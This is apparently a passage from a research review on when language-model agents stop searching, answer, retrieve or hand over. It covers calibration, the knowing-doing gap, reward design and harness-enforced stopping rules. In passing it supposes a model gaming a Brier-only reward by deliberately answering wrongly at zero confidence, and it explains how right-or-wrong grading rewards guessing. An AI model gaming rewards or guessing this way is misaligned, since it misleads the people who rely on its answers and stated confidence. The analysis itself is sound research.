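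Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, which they acknowledge is a simplification. A penalty that rose with the number of recent questions would be more realistic, but none of these studies measures how quickly it should rise. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a simulated user who answered a fifth of the questions with remarks such as "I don't remember exactly", and REVOIR still performed well. Careless approval is harder to handle than these honest non-answers because it looks like a real answer.

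By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. New users turned approval off completely in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users watch the work and step in when necessary, instead of checking every step. However, some users may have just grown tired of approving actions, which would produce similar figures, and the data don't show how carefully anyone read the requests. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

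Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. This is a good argument against asking about everything, but not against asking before irreversible actions, which a person can't correct afterward. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that asked for approval only before irreversible actions would ask about once in every 125 tool calls.

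## When agents judge correctly but do not stop

In decision theory, an agent stops once its beliefs favour stopping. Language models don't always do this. Some correctly judge that a source has nothing to offer but keep querying it, while others work out which option is best but choose a different one. Researchers call this difference between judgment and action the knowing-doing gap. Where the gap is large, correcting an agent's confidence may not change when it stops.

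### A search tool that stops working

The most detailed evidence comes from *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, in which Zhang and colleagues gave seven agents a search tool and controlled when it failed. Each question required combining two facts from encyclopedia articles and had its own collection of ten paragraphs, two of which contained those facts. An agent could take up to eight actions, and each time it could search, look up a keyword in the current article, or give a final answer.

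When the tool failed, it returned a paragraph from another question's collection, which was almost always useless. There were six conditions: the tool never failed, always failed, recovered after one, two or three failures, or worked twice and then failed. An agent would therefore do badly in some conditions if it gave up at the first bad result, and in others if it never gave up.

To learn what an agent thought of a result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked on the copy whether the last result was useful or useless. The agent doing the search never saw this question, so the question couldn't affect what it did. On other copies, they asked three of the agents to estimate their chance of success if they kept searching and if they answered at once.

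### Why success rates cannot reveal the stopping rule

Agents that stop for different reasons can have the same success rate. Suppose one agent always answers on its sixth action, another on its last allowed action, and a third after five useless results in a row. If the tool never works, all three answer from memory and are right equally often. The table shows when each one answers.

| The agent answers | Tool always fails, 8 actions | Tool always fails, 16 actions | Only the third result is useful, 16 actions |
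|---|---|---|---|
| on its sixth action | 6th | 6th | 6th |
| on its last action | 8th | 16th | 16th |
| after five useless results in a row | 6th | 6th | 9th |

Only the agent in the last row responds to the evidence when deciding whether to stop. An agent that waits for the deadline uses every step it has, and one that stops at a fixed step abandons a tool whether it is recovering or has failed for good.

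Zhang and colleagues detect the difference by comparing decisions at the same step:

Δ is the probability that an agent answers when it has judged every result so far useless, minus the probability that it answers when it has judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful.

The researchers calculate Δ from decisions made after three to six results. It is zero for an agent that stops at a set time or at the deadline, and positive for one that stops after a long run of useless results. Even an agent that always followed the rule of five would score only about a third, because the rule never applies after three or four results. Δ can also be negative, since an agent that found something useful earlier may reasonably answer. The researchers therefore separately estimated how much each further judgment that a result was useless changed the chance of answering, after allowing for earlier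 useful results.

### Accurate judgments with little effect

Every model whose judgments the researchers recorded labeled a failed tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Most also recognized useful results: when they first retrieved a paragraph containing a necessary fact, they labeled it useful 77% to 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B did so only 57% of the time.

Yet after five judgments of "useless" in a row, five of the seven agents each answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, reached that point on 284 questions and answered one of them. When the harness made it answer at that point, it was right on 114. In one run, it recalled at its sixth step that the person in question was in a band, but it kept searching until it ran out of actions.

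For the three smallest models, the researchers went back to the point where the agent had judged five results in a row useless, and forced it to answer there. These answers were right 15% to 17% of the time. Agents left to continue made about 2.5 more tool calls and were right 0.5% to 6.5% of the time. Continuing therefore lowered accuracy, besides using more calls, mostly because the agents ran out of actions without answering. However, the tools in this comparison never recovered after five failures, which the agents couldn't have known.

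In these three models, each additional result they judged useless lowered the chance of answering by one or two percentage points. An agent that weighed the evidence should become more likely to answer as useless results accumulate.

No single mistaken belief explains why all three agents kept searching. Qwen3-8B overestimated its chance of success if it continued, which may explain its persistence. But Qwen2.5-7B overestimated its chance if it answered at once, which should have made it quick to answer, and Llama-3.1-8B underestimated that chance. The agents' actions also often contradicted their estimates. When their own estimates favoured answering, Llama answered at 32 of 595 decision points and Qwen2.5-7B at 267 of 2,443.

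### Telling the agent more

The original instructions omitted how many actions the agent had, that an unanswered question counted as wrong, and that the agent could answer from memory. Continuing to search was arguably reasonable under those instructions, so Zhang and colleagues supplied the missing information in separate experiments.

Permission to answer from memory barely affected two of the three smallest models. It made Qwen3-8B answer sooner, but without regard to the evidence. When the tool was set to fail three times and then recover, the model answered 55% of the questions before seeing any real result.

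Stating the budget and showing a countdown did make the small models answer. With a tool that always failed, 51% to 79% of their answers came on the last possible action. Doubling the budget moved the typical answer from the eighth action to the sixteenth, and the agents made about twice as many tool calls without being right more often. Waiting for a known deadline is harmless if searches are free, but the small models also waited when each call had a price.

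Claude Haiku 4.5 responded much better to the price. It answered nearly every question and got 66% right, compared with 61% under the rule the harness enforced. Part of this lead may come from a better method of reading its answers, which the researchers hadn't used in the earlier runs. When it stopped still didn't depend on the evidence, so an agent can do well on these questions without using what it finds to decide when to stop.

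The researchers also wrote the stopping rule into the prompt, telling the agent to answer after five useless results in a row. Llama-3.1-8B and the larger Qwen3-32B partly followed it, with Δ values of 0.09 and 0.08, compared with 0.37 and 0.33 when the harness enforced the rule. The other two open models often answered early regardless of their judgments.

Finally, they showed the three smallest models a running count of their useless judgments and asked them to weigh continuing against answering. Δ stayed between −0.14 and −0.24, so losing count alone did not explain why the models continued. Qwen2.5-7B's success rate rose from 19% to 36%, but it did this by answering early regardless of the evidence.

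### Letting the harness apply the rule

In the enforced version, the harness removed the search and lookup actions after five consecutive judgments of "useless", so the agent could only answer. The table gives average success over the six conditions. Sonnet 5 is a larger Anthropic model, and Search-R1 is the trained search agent from the SeekBench study. A dash means the researchers did not run that combination.

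| Agent | No help | Budget stated | Rule enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2% | 32.8% | 23.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3% | 31.2% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8% | 46.4% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% | 58.1% | 57.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.1% | – | 59.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.2% | – | 65.3% |
| Search-R1 | 40.3% | – | 42.7% |

Success rose for every agent, although Sonnet 5's gain could be due to chance, since it was measured on only 100 questions. With a tool that always failed, Haiku's success rose from 0% to 38%.

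Stating the budget worked about as well as the enforced rule for most of the open models, and much better for Qwen2.5-7B, whose main fault was answering too early. The rule's advantage is that its stopping point doesn't change with the budget. When the budget was 16 actions and the tool always failed, Qwen3-8B made 12.0 calls per question if told the budget and 5.5 under the enforced rule. Using both together raised Qwen2.5-7B to 37.5%, and none of the open models did significantly worse with both than with either alone.

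For the three smallest models, the rule did 1 to 3 percentage points better with the agent's own judgments than with random judgments that labeled results useless equally often. A crude detector that labeled a result useless if it shared few words with the question worked about as well as the agents' judgments.

Asking for the judgments required three to five extra model calls per question. If each call counted as much as a search, the enforced rule would be worse than stating the budget. But the harness can often extract the judgment from the agent's reasoning instead. Simple keyword matching kept success within one point of the enforced rule's for Llama and both Qwen3 models. It didn't work for Qwen2.5-7B, which rarely wrote a judgment down.

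The result held on 300 new questions and on a fact-checking task, where the rule raised success by 13 to 20 points because a guess is right half the time. But the failures were simulated, and the researchers chose the limit of five for tools that recovered after at most three failures. When they tried tools that recovered after five failures, the rule forced an answer just before the tools recovered, and Qwen3-8B's success fell from 41% to 20%. A designer would have to base the limit on how long real outages last.

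Real tools also return partial, outdated or wrong information, which is harder to recognise than an off-topic paragraph. In a harder version of the test, the failed tool returned paragraphs that were on the right topic but irrelevant to the question. The agents called these useless 84% to 97% of the time, and after five such judgments they answered on 2% to 23% of questions. The gap between judgment and action was smaller for most of the models but did not disappear.

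### Stronger and reasoning models

Claude Sonnet 5 is a partial exception. At the same step, it was 12 percentage points more likely to answer if the tool had failed from the start than if it had worked at first. The researchers did not save most of its judgments, so this comparison is based on when the tool failed, not on how the model judged the results. Sonnet 5 answered 69 of 100 questions when the tool always failed. But it still used up all its actions on 29 of the 65 questions where the harness would have intervened, and the rule raised its success with a failed tool from 40% to 51%.

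Turning on reasoning made Qwen3-32B answer sooner, apparently regardless of the evidence. When the tool always failed, the model answered 97% of the questions, compared with 11% without reasoning. But when the tool was going to recover after two failures, it answered 47% of the questions before seeing a real result, up from 2%. Answering early raised success from 46% to 54% across four of the conditions, but when the model also knew its budget, reasoning lowered success from 58% to 53%.

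Search-R1, a model trained to search, also often kept searching after judging its results useless. When the search tool failed, it answered from memory after one or two searches on 27% of questions and searched until it ran out of actions on 45%. It was no more likely to answer when the tool had been failing for longer. However, it also called 89% of real results useless, so its judgments were a poor guide to when it should stop.

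### The gap in other decisions

The same gap can make an agent explore too little. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, had Google's Gemma 2 27B repeatedly choose among buttons with unknown average rewards. They told it to use a standard algorithm that raises the scores of buttons it has seldom tried, because trying those would reveal more. The model identified the highest-scoring button 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the best of those it had already tried. Making the model try every button once brought it close to the algorithm's performance.

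*PaperGuide* (2026) repeated this test with three buttons and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. After a correct calculation, the model chose the right button 41.6% of the time, not much better than the 33% expected from guessing. A version trained to read scientific papers chose correctly 50.3% of the time.

In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) looked for the gap in the decision to use a tool at all. They gave four small models a calculator for arithmetic and a search tool for factual questions, and counted a tool as necessary if the model failed at least once in ten attempts without it. By that standard, the models made the wrong choice on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions.

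Cheng and colleagues then trained one simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether it needed the tool, and another to predict whether it would call it. Both were often accurate, but they relied on almost unrelated patterns when the model began its response. In most of the mismatches between need and action that the researchers traced, the first classifier was right and the model's action was wrong. Forcing or blocking tool calls according to the first classifier reduced mismatches by 35% to 77%.

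These figures probably overstate how often a model acted against its own correct judgment. The researchers trained the classifier on the correct answers, so it may have extracted information that the model never used. The definition of necessity is also strict. A model that solves a problem 93% of the time will more often than not fail at least once in ten attempts, but a perfect calculator would raise its accuracy by only 7 percentage points, so skipping the calculator could be the better decision.

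*From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models' stated judgments about which tools a task required with the tools they then used. On tasks that required no tool, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning correctly judged that none was needed 45% of the time, but it used one anyway in nearly all of those cases. It still completed 96% of these tasks, so its success rate did not reveal the needless calls. Reasoning helped when a tool was necessary. The standard version of Qwen3-235B identified the right tools but failed to use them correctly on 44% of such tasks, compared with 4% for the reasoning version.

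*STOCKTAKE* (2026) points out that earlier evidence for the gap doesn't show how much a correct judgment was worth. Ignoring a correct judgment does little harm if acting on it would barely have changed the outcome. The benchmark therefore compares each agent in a long simulated task with a Bayesian program that receives the same observations. Zhang and colleagues addressed the same problem on a smaller scale by making agents answer after five useless results and comparing the outcomes.

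### Why better calibration is not enough

An agent that always waits until its last allowed action to answer will do so whether it gives its current answer a 30% or a 95% chance of being right, so even perfect calibration wouldn't reduce the number of searches it runs. Likewise, putting a calibrated estimate in the prompt can change when an agent stops only if the agent uses that estimate to decide.

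The experiment on declining to answer shows that agents need both good probabilities and a rule that uses them. Wang and colleagues varied the penalty for a wrong answer and found that telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. They then made the decision for the models, applying the best threshold for each penalty to the confidence the models had already stated. On Humanity's Last Exam, when a wrong answer lost much more than a right one gained, this raised Gemini 3 Flash's average score from −0.52 to −0.17. All ten models improved, but they still scored below the zero they would have got by never answering, because their stated confidence was too high for even the right threshold to work well.

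Calibration should matter more where confidence already determines the choice. In the multiple-choice experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, changing a model's internal confidence changed how often it declined to answer. The model made that decision after a single question, while an agent deciding whether to abandon a search tool has to combine evidence from many steps. This difference might explain why confidence affected the decision to decline, while agents' judgments hardly affected whether they abandoned the tool, but no experiment has compared the two decisions in the same models.

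### Are the stated judgments what the agent really believes?

One reply to this evidence is that the agents may have acted on their real beliefs, and that their stated judgments did not express those beliefs. An agent could sincerely call five results useless and still expect the sixth to help. The researchers did ask the agents about the value of continuing, but those estimates were also statements made on request, so they may not express the agents' real beliefs either.

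Good evidence shows that such statements can be unreliable. When Cheng and colleagues asked models whether they needed a calculator, the answers were only weakly related to whether they actually needed one. Asking also changed whether the models used the calculator on 18% to 49% of the problems. *From Knowing to Acting* also found mismatches in the other direction. On 39% of the tasks that required no tool, the standard version of Qwen3-235B wrongly judged that it needed one but correctly used none. If the model were simply failing to carry out its stated judgments, we would not expect it to act correctly so often when those judgments were wrong.

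A model's stated confidence may also result from its decision instead of causing it. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 reported its confidence on factual questions, and this differed much more between questions it chose to answer and those it declined than between right and wrong answers. Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence and token probabilities each captured only part of a model's internal information about its confidence. Both helped predict when the model would decline to answer, although stated confidence predicted whether it was right less well than token probabilities did.

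The reply is less convincing for the failing search tool, because the agents also wrote judgments in their reasoning without being asked. These matched the judgments on the copied conversations 87% to 96% of the time. After writing five times in a row that a result was useless, Llama-3.1-8B answered on 1 of 266 questions and Qwen3-8B on 1 of 287. The models generated their next action from text that included these judgments, yet the judgments hardly affected it. Still, the judgments may not have captured everything the agents believed about whether to continue.

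If the reply is right, correcting an agent's stated confidence might not change the beliefs that govern its actions, although training that improved those hidden beliefs might still change when the agent stops. The harness can use the stated judgments either way, since they only have to identify a failed tool. Researchers could test whether a model uses its internal pattern for needing a tool by strengthening or weakening that pattern and counting the tool calls. Cheng and colleagues intervened only on the pattern that predicted the action, which reversed the model's choice in 66% to 100% of the cases they tried to correct.

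## Correcting confidence before the agent decides

Some agents act on their probability estimates, but the estimates are wrong, as Barkan and colleagues found when models accepted too many contracts. A designer can try to correct such an agent's estimates and still let it decide when to stop. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) does this by estimating the probabilities separately and putting them in the agent's prompt, along with the penalty for each action. The paper tests this on three tasks with Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

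### Checking boxes for a prize

In the simplest task, one of several boxes contains a prize worth 1. At each step, the agent can check a box or end the game by committing to one. Each check multiplies the prize's value by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so a smaller γ means each check reduces the value more.

Suppose the prize is in box A with probability 0.04, B with probability 0.68 and C with probability 0.28, and γ is 0.2. Committing to B at once is worth 0.68. If the agent checks B first, it finds the prize 68% of the time and collects 0.2. Otherwise, the probability of C rises to 0.28/0.32 = 0.875, and committing to C is worth 0.2 × 0.875 = 0.175. Checking is worth 0.68 × 0.2 + 0.32 × 0.175 = 0.192, so the agent should commit to B at once.

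Ding and colleagues summarise the best policy as committing when the highest probability is greater than γ, and otherwise checking the likeliest box. This rule is exact for two boxes, because a single check always reveals where the prize is and is worth exactly γ. With three boxes, the agent may still be unsure after a check, so checking can be worth less than γ. If γ were 0.7 in the example, an agent following the rule would check, even though checking would be worth 0.672 and committing 0.68. Checking is the better choice only when γ is above about 0.71.

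The researchers compared the model's choices with the exact best policy in 100 games with three boxes. Without the probabilities, the model followed this policy in 23% of the games. That doesn't show poor reasoning, since no agent could have known which box was likeliest. When the researchers supplied the probabilities, the model followed the best policy in 94% of the games, and its average reward rose from 0.476 to 0.625, close to the maximum of 0.649. With reasoning turned off, it followed the best policy in only 20% of the games, even with the probabilities. In the example above, it checked A, the least likely box, then B, and then committed to C, by which time the prize was worth 0.04.

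### Deciding whether to look something up

Outside such games, someone has to estimate the probabilities. In the second task, the agent answered factual questions, many of them obscure, either from memory or after retrieving a document, which multiplied the reward by γ. It should retrieve when

γ × (chance of being right after retrieval) ≥ (chance of being right from memory).

Suppose γ is 0.5 and the agent has a 58% chance of being right after retrieval, so retrieving is worth 0.29. If the agent estimates that it has an 85% chance of being right from memory, it will answer at once. If its real chance is 20%, it loses 0.09. Lowering its estimate below 29% would make it retrieve first.

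Qwen answered only 22.6% of the questions correctly from memory, and its expected calibration error was 0.618, so its stated confidence probably averaged about 84%. Ding and colleagues reduced the error to 0.029 with isotonic regression, which recalibrates confidence without ever giving a higher stated confidence a lower corrected value. For example, a model might give 100 answers at each of three confidence levels and get 15 right at 70%, 11 at 80% and 30 at 90%. Accuracy falls between 70% and 80%, so the method merges those two levels and corrects both to 13%, their combined accuracy. It corrects 90% to 30%.

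Other methods fit simpler curves. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every score by the same number, so dividing by 2 turns 90% into 75%. It can't move a score from above 50% to below 50%, so it could not have corrected Qwen's confidence. Platt scaling can move scores across 50% because it also shifts the log-odds up or down. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) describes isotonic regression as a more flexible alternative to both, though a flexible curve usually needs more past cases to fit. The low error doesn't show that the corrected confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, since always stating 23% would also have brought the error close to zero.

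The table shows the results on 1,000 questions, with γ chosen at random between 0.1 and 0.65.

| Policy | Questions with retrieval | Right answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer from memory | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always retrieve | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Agent decides, reasoning off | 97.7% | 61.9% | 0.244 |
| Agent decides, reasoning on | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Agent decides with recalibrated confidence | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

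With recalibrated confidence, the agent retrieved more often when γ was high and less often when it was low (a higher γ means retrieval reduces the reward less). But the reward rose by only 0.010, which could be due to chance with 1,000 questions. A rule based on the two average accuracies, retrieving whenever γ is above 0.39, would earn a reward of roughly 0.26.

One reason the large correction achieved so little is that an error in a probability does no harm unless it changes the decision, as in the earlier patch example. Another is that Qwen's stated confidence had probably only partly affected its choices before the correction. Retrieval was never worth more than about 0.65 × 0.58 = 0.38, so an agent that believed it had an 84% chance of answering correctly from memory should almost never have retrieved. Qwen retrieved for 61% of the questions.

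### Learning probabilities from past files

In the third task, the agent had to load a data file and answer a question about it without knowing which character separated the columns, which quotation mark the file used, or whether to skip the first row. The file's name gave clues. The agent could test any of these details or run its code using its best guess. The tests were always reliable. Each test and each run multiplied the reward by a discount factor.

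Whether the agent should test first depends on these discounts. Suppose it has a 67% chance of guessing each of three details correctly, and so a 30% chance of guessing all three. If each test and each run multiplies the reward by 0.8, testing all three details and then running the code is worth 0.8⁴ = 0.41. Running the code at once, and testing only if it fails, is worth 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.41 = 0.47, so the agent should run the code first. If a run instead reduces the reward as much as four tests do, testing first is worth 0.21 and running first is worth 0.18, so the agent should test first.

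Ding and colleagues trained a small model on 1,400 files to predict a file's format from its name. It predicted each format detail correctly 67% of the time, about the highest accuracy possible from the clues in the name. Adding its probabilities to the agent's prompt raised the average reward from 0.229 to 0.240. After reinforcement learning on the task, the average reward was 0.259 without the probabilities and 0.268 with them.

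The agent that trained without the probabilities had seen the same files, so it could in principle have learned what the names implied. Instead it learned to test before its first run every time, regardless of what a run cost. The agent that had the probabilities varied its approach with the costs. Its advantage was 0.022 when a run cost half as much as a test and 0.012 when they cost the same. When a run cost two or four times as much as a test, the two agents did not differ reliably, presumably because testing first was then a good strategy.

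The benefit also depended on good probabilities. The reward was 0.251 both when the researchers degraded the predictor so that it was right only 52% of the time and when they treated every option as equally likely. When they made the predictor confidently wrong, the reward fell to 0.203. Because performance declined gradually, Ding and colleagues conclude that the method tolerates imperfect estimates. But all three results are below the 0.259 that ordinary training achieved without probabilities, though the smaller differences may be due to chance.

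### Rewarding honest confidence

A designer can also train the model to state better probabilities itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning on questions gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and claiming certainty carries no penalty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a method called RLCR that subtracts a Brier penalty. If the model states confidence q, its reward is

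1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer, and −q² for a wrong one.

The table shows what a model earns if its answer has a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

If p is the true chance that the answer is right and q is the model's stated confidence, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². This is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its confidence honestly. The average reward is then p², so the model also does better by finding an answer that is more likely to be right.

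Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model that honestly reported a 60% chance of being correct would lose 0.24 on average, while one that deliberately gave a wrong answer with 0% confidence would lose nothing. RLCR also rewards correctness, so the honest answer earns 0.36 on average and the deliberate mistake earns 0.

The penalty must also have a limit. The logarithmic score, another common measure, also rewards honesty, but its penalty for a confident mistake has no upper bound. If it replaced the Brier penalty, the honest answer would average −0.07, so the deliberate mistake would again be better.

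Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model had good reason to be unsure of some answers. After ordinary training, its calibration error was 0.37 and its confidence didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones at all. After RLCR, its calibration error was 0.03 and its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.69. Accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0% after ordinary training and 62.1% after RLCR.

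The trained model wrote a short analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. When the researchers told it to skip the analysis, its calibration error rose to 0.09, but it wrote less than half as much. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward, not the extra reasoning.

RLCR improves the model's estimate of whether its current answer is right. In these experiments, the model couldn't search for information, and its reward didn't depend on when it stopped.

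### Scoring each step by the final outcome

An agent in the middle of a long task may have no answer to rate yet. Hathidara therefore trained an agent to predict at every step whether its whole attempt would succeed. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B made six attempts at each task in ALFWorld, a text-based household game. If the agent stated confidence c at a step, its reward for that step was 1 − (c − Y)², where Y was 1 if the attempt eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. As with RLCR, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence matches the agent's actual chance of success.

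Four versions of this reward cut the calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, without noticeably changing the agent's success rate of about 20%. Much of the improvement came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeded. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the 5.7% of steps that belonged to successful attempts. This share is lower than the success rate because failed attempts had more steps. Always stating 5.7% would have given a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

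In the first three steps, the agent's confidence became better at separating attempts that would succeed from those that would fail. Its AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, compared with 0.71 for a version rewarded only for writing its confidence in the right format. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

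This improvement came mostly from recognising which tasks were difficult. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, training had not detectably changed how well the agent told them apart. The trained agent could therefore judge sooner whether to hand a task to a person, but was no better at deciding whether to abandon an attempt and retry. Even the benefit for handing over was limited. If the agent had attempted only the half of the tasks it was most confident about, it would have succeeded at about 36% of them before training and 35% to 36% afterwards.

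The results were more encouraging in TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, where training made the agent better at telling good attempts from bad ones in the first three steps. However, the improvement disappeared over the full attempt. In a simulated online shop, the agent succeeded too rarely for a clear result.

### When the tasks or the agent change

A correction fitted to past cases can make confidence less accurate on new ones. Suppose a designer finds that an agent is right only 20% of the time when it states 85% confidence on obscure questions, and lowers its confidence to match. If the agent then gets questions about well-known subjects, and is right 60% of the time when it states 85%, the correction makes it underconfident. With γ at 0.5, it would retrieve a document for every such question, although answering immediately would be worth 0.6 on average and retrieving would be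 worth only 0.5 even if the document always gave the right answer.

RLCR had the same problem, though it still erred toward overconfidence. On six sets of questions unlike those in its training, its calibration error was 0.21, seven times its error on familiar questions. This was still much lower than the 0.46 after ordinary training or the original model's 0.40. When the researchers sampled several answers to the same unfamiliar question, the model's confidence in incompatible answers often added up to more than 100%.

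In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), one version of a calibration method worked well on familiar data but did worse than the model's raw token probabilities when the researchers moved it between two sets of mathematics problems. Other methods transferred better. *CALIBER* (2026) reports that training a model to state one confidence before reasoning and another afterwards lowered calibration errors on two unfamiliar sets of questions, compared with the best single-confidence method. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), a calibrator separate from the model increased its advantage over other methods when it moved from mathematics to factual questions, but it transferred less well to models whose internal activity had changed more.

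Replacing the agent can make predictions of success less accurate even if the tasks stay the same. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, tested programs that watch a coding agent's run and predict whether it will succeed. The test used ten models and 500 software problems, and applied the programs to agents they had not been trained on. The errors usually differed little between agents. But the predictions consistently overstated GPT-5-mini's chance of success by about 14 percentage points and understated Claude Opus 4.6's by about 11, even after an adjustment for how often each agent succeeded. Cao did not confirm the pattern on a second set of tasks. A designer who looked only at the average over all agents could miss a large error for the one in use.

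The remedy depends on what has changed. If the mix of tasks has changed but each kind of task is as hard as before, the designer can give more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones. If the same kind of task has become easier or harder for the agent, reweighting won't help, and the designer needs to collect new outcomes.

### What another step would add

To decide whether to stop, an agent needs to know how likely its current answer is to be correct and how likely it would be to succeed after another step. Even perfect calibration of its confidence in the current answer provides only the first estimate. Ding and colleagues supplied both estimates for factual questions, but they used the same average chance of success after retrieval for every question.

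Using that average for every question can make the agent retrieve when it should answer from memory. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of answering each of two questions correctly from memory. Retrieving a document would raise the chance to 80% for the first question but only to 25% for the second. With γ at 0.5, retrieval is worth 0.40 for the first and 0.125 for the second, so the agent should look up the first and answer the second from memory. If it uses the average of 58% for both, it retrieves both times and loses 0.075 on the second question.

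*Scores Are Not Decisions* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about choosing how many tools to give an agent before it starts. Suppose the tools chosen so far have a 50% chance of being sufficient, and adding another subtracts 0.12 from the payoff. The next tool is worth adding if there is a 30% chance that it is the only one missing, but not if that chance is 5%, so knowing the 50% isn't enough to decide whether to add it. On 67 customer-service tasks, a program trained on the difference between stopping and continuing had an average payoff of 0.400. One that stopped when the current tools were probably sufficient averaged 0.352, and the best possible result was 0.513.

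Handing a task to someone else raises a similar problem. Two attempts may each have an 82% risk of failure, but an expert may be able to rescue only one of them. The agent should hand over that one and abandon the other. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured how often this matters by replaying an ALFWorld agent's attempts up to a chosen point and then testing what happened if the agent continued, handed over to an expert or quit. When the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%.

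Recalibration could not separate these cases. Platt scaling cut the calibration error of the agent's confidence from 0.463 to 0.006, but decisions based on the rescaled confidence were no better. The researchers then trained the same type of predictor on the same inputs to estimate the payoff from handing over instead of the chance of failure. The average shortfall from the best choice fell from 0.51 to 0.09, and to 0.07 when the predictor also estimated the payoff from continuing.

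The expert in that comparison was unrealistically reliable. A live test on 300 new tasks used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the expert instead. A program trained on the payoffs of each option handed over 35% of the tasks, and 45% of the tasks succeeded. A program that acted on the risk of failure handed over more tasks (48%), but fewer succeeded (37%). The gains were small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the choice was between continuing and having the same model check its answer and try again.

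Replaying an attempt from the same point, once stopping and once continuing, is a practical way to measure the value of each choice, as Zhang and colleagues did with the failing search tool. A designer could use the two outcomes to correct the agent's estimates of both values. But the designer must be able to restart the task partway through, which is easier with a saved copy of some code than with a customer conversation.

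An agent with good estimates may still choose badly. In *Bellman Language Models*, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) asked a language model to estimate the probabilities in a simulated coding task and had a standard algorithm choose the actions. The algorithm's choices were as good as those based on the true probabilities, but the model did worse when it chose for itself. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) tested agents with fabricated evidence about events that nobody could predict. The agents' stated probabilities moved by 3 percentage points, while their decisions moved by 48.

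## Training the decision to stop and imposing it from outside

Since better estimates don't guarantee better choices, some designers work directly on the decision to stop. They either train the agent to stop at the right moment or have software outside the model control when it may stop. What the agent learns depends on the reward, and the usual reward encourages both guessing and needless search.

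### Rewarding only right answers

Most search agents learn from a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", as *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes. Searching doesn't reduce the reward. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of answering an obscure question correctly from memory and a 22% chance after a search. For a familiar question, the chances are 95% and 96%. The table compares the agent's average reward under this scheme and under one that also subtracts 3 for a wrong answer and 0.1 for a search.

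| Question | What the agent does | Reward for right answers only | Reward with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure | answers from memory | 0.20 | −2.20 |
| Obscure | searches, then answers | 0.22 | −2.22 |
| Obscure | says it doesn't know | 0 | 0 |
| Familiar | answers from memory | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Familiar | searches, then answers | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Familiar | says it doesn't know | 0 | 0 |

If only right answers count, the agent should search and then answer each question, however little the search adds. With the penalties, it should decline the obscure question and answer the familiar one without searching. This holds even if the agent's probabilities are perfectly calibrated.

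Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests reward language models in general for guessing. These tests grade answers as simply right or wrong, so a model that always guesses scores higher than an equally knowledgeable one that admits what it doesn't know. United Nations University's *Why AI Keeps Making Up Facts* lists SWE-bench, a test of software patches, among the tests graded this way.

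Their remedy is to state a penalty in the test's instructions. One such instruction would be to answer only if more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points and a right answer gains 1. The earlier rule for when to ship a patch gives the same threshold, and for any threshold t, the matching penalty is t/(1 − t). But Wang and colleagues found that models hardly ever declined to answer even when told of very large penalties, so the penalty probably has to apply during training too.

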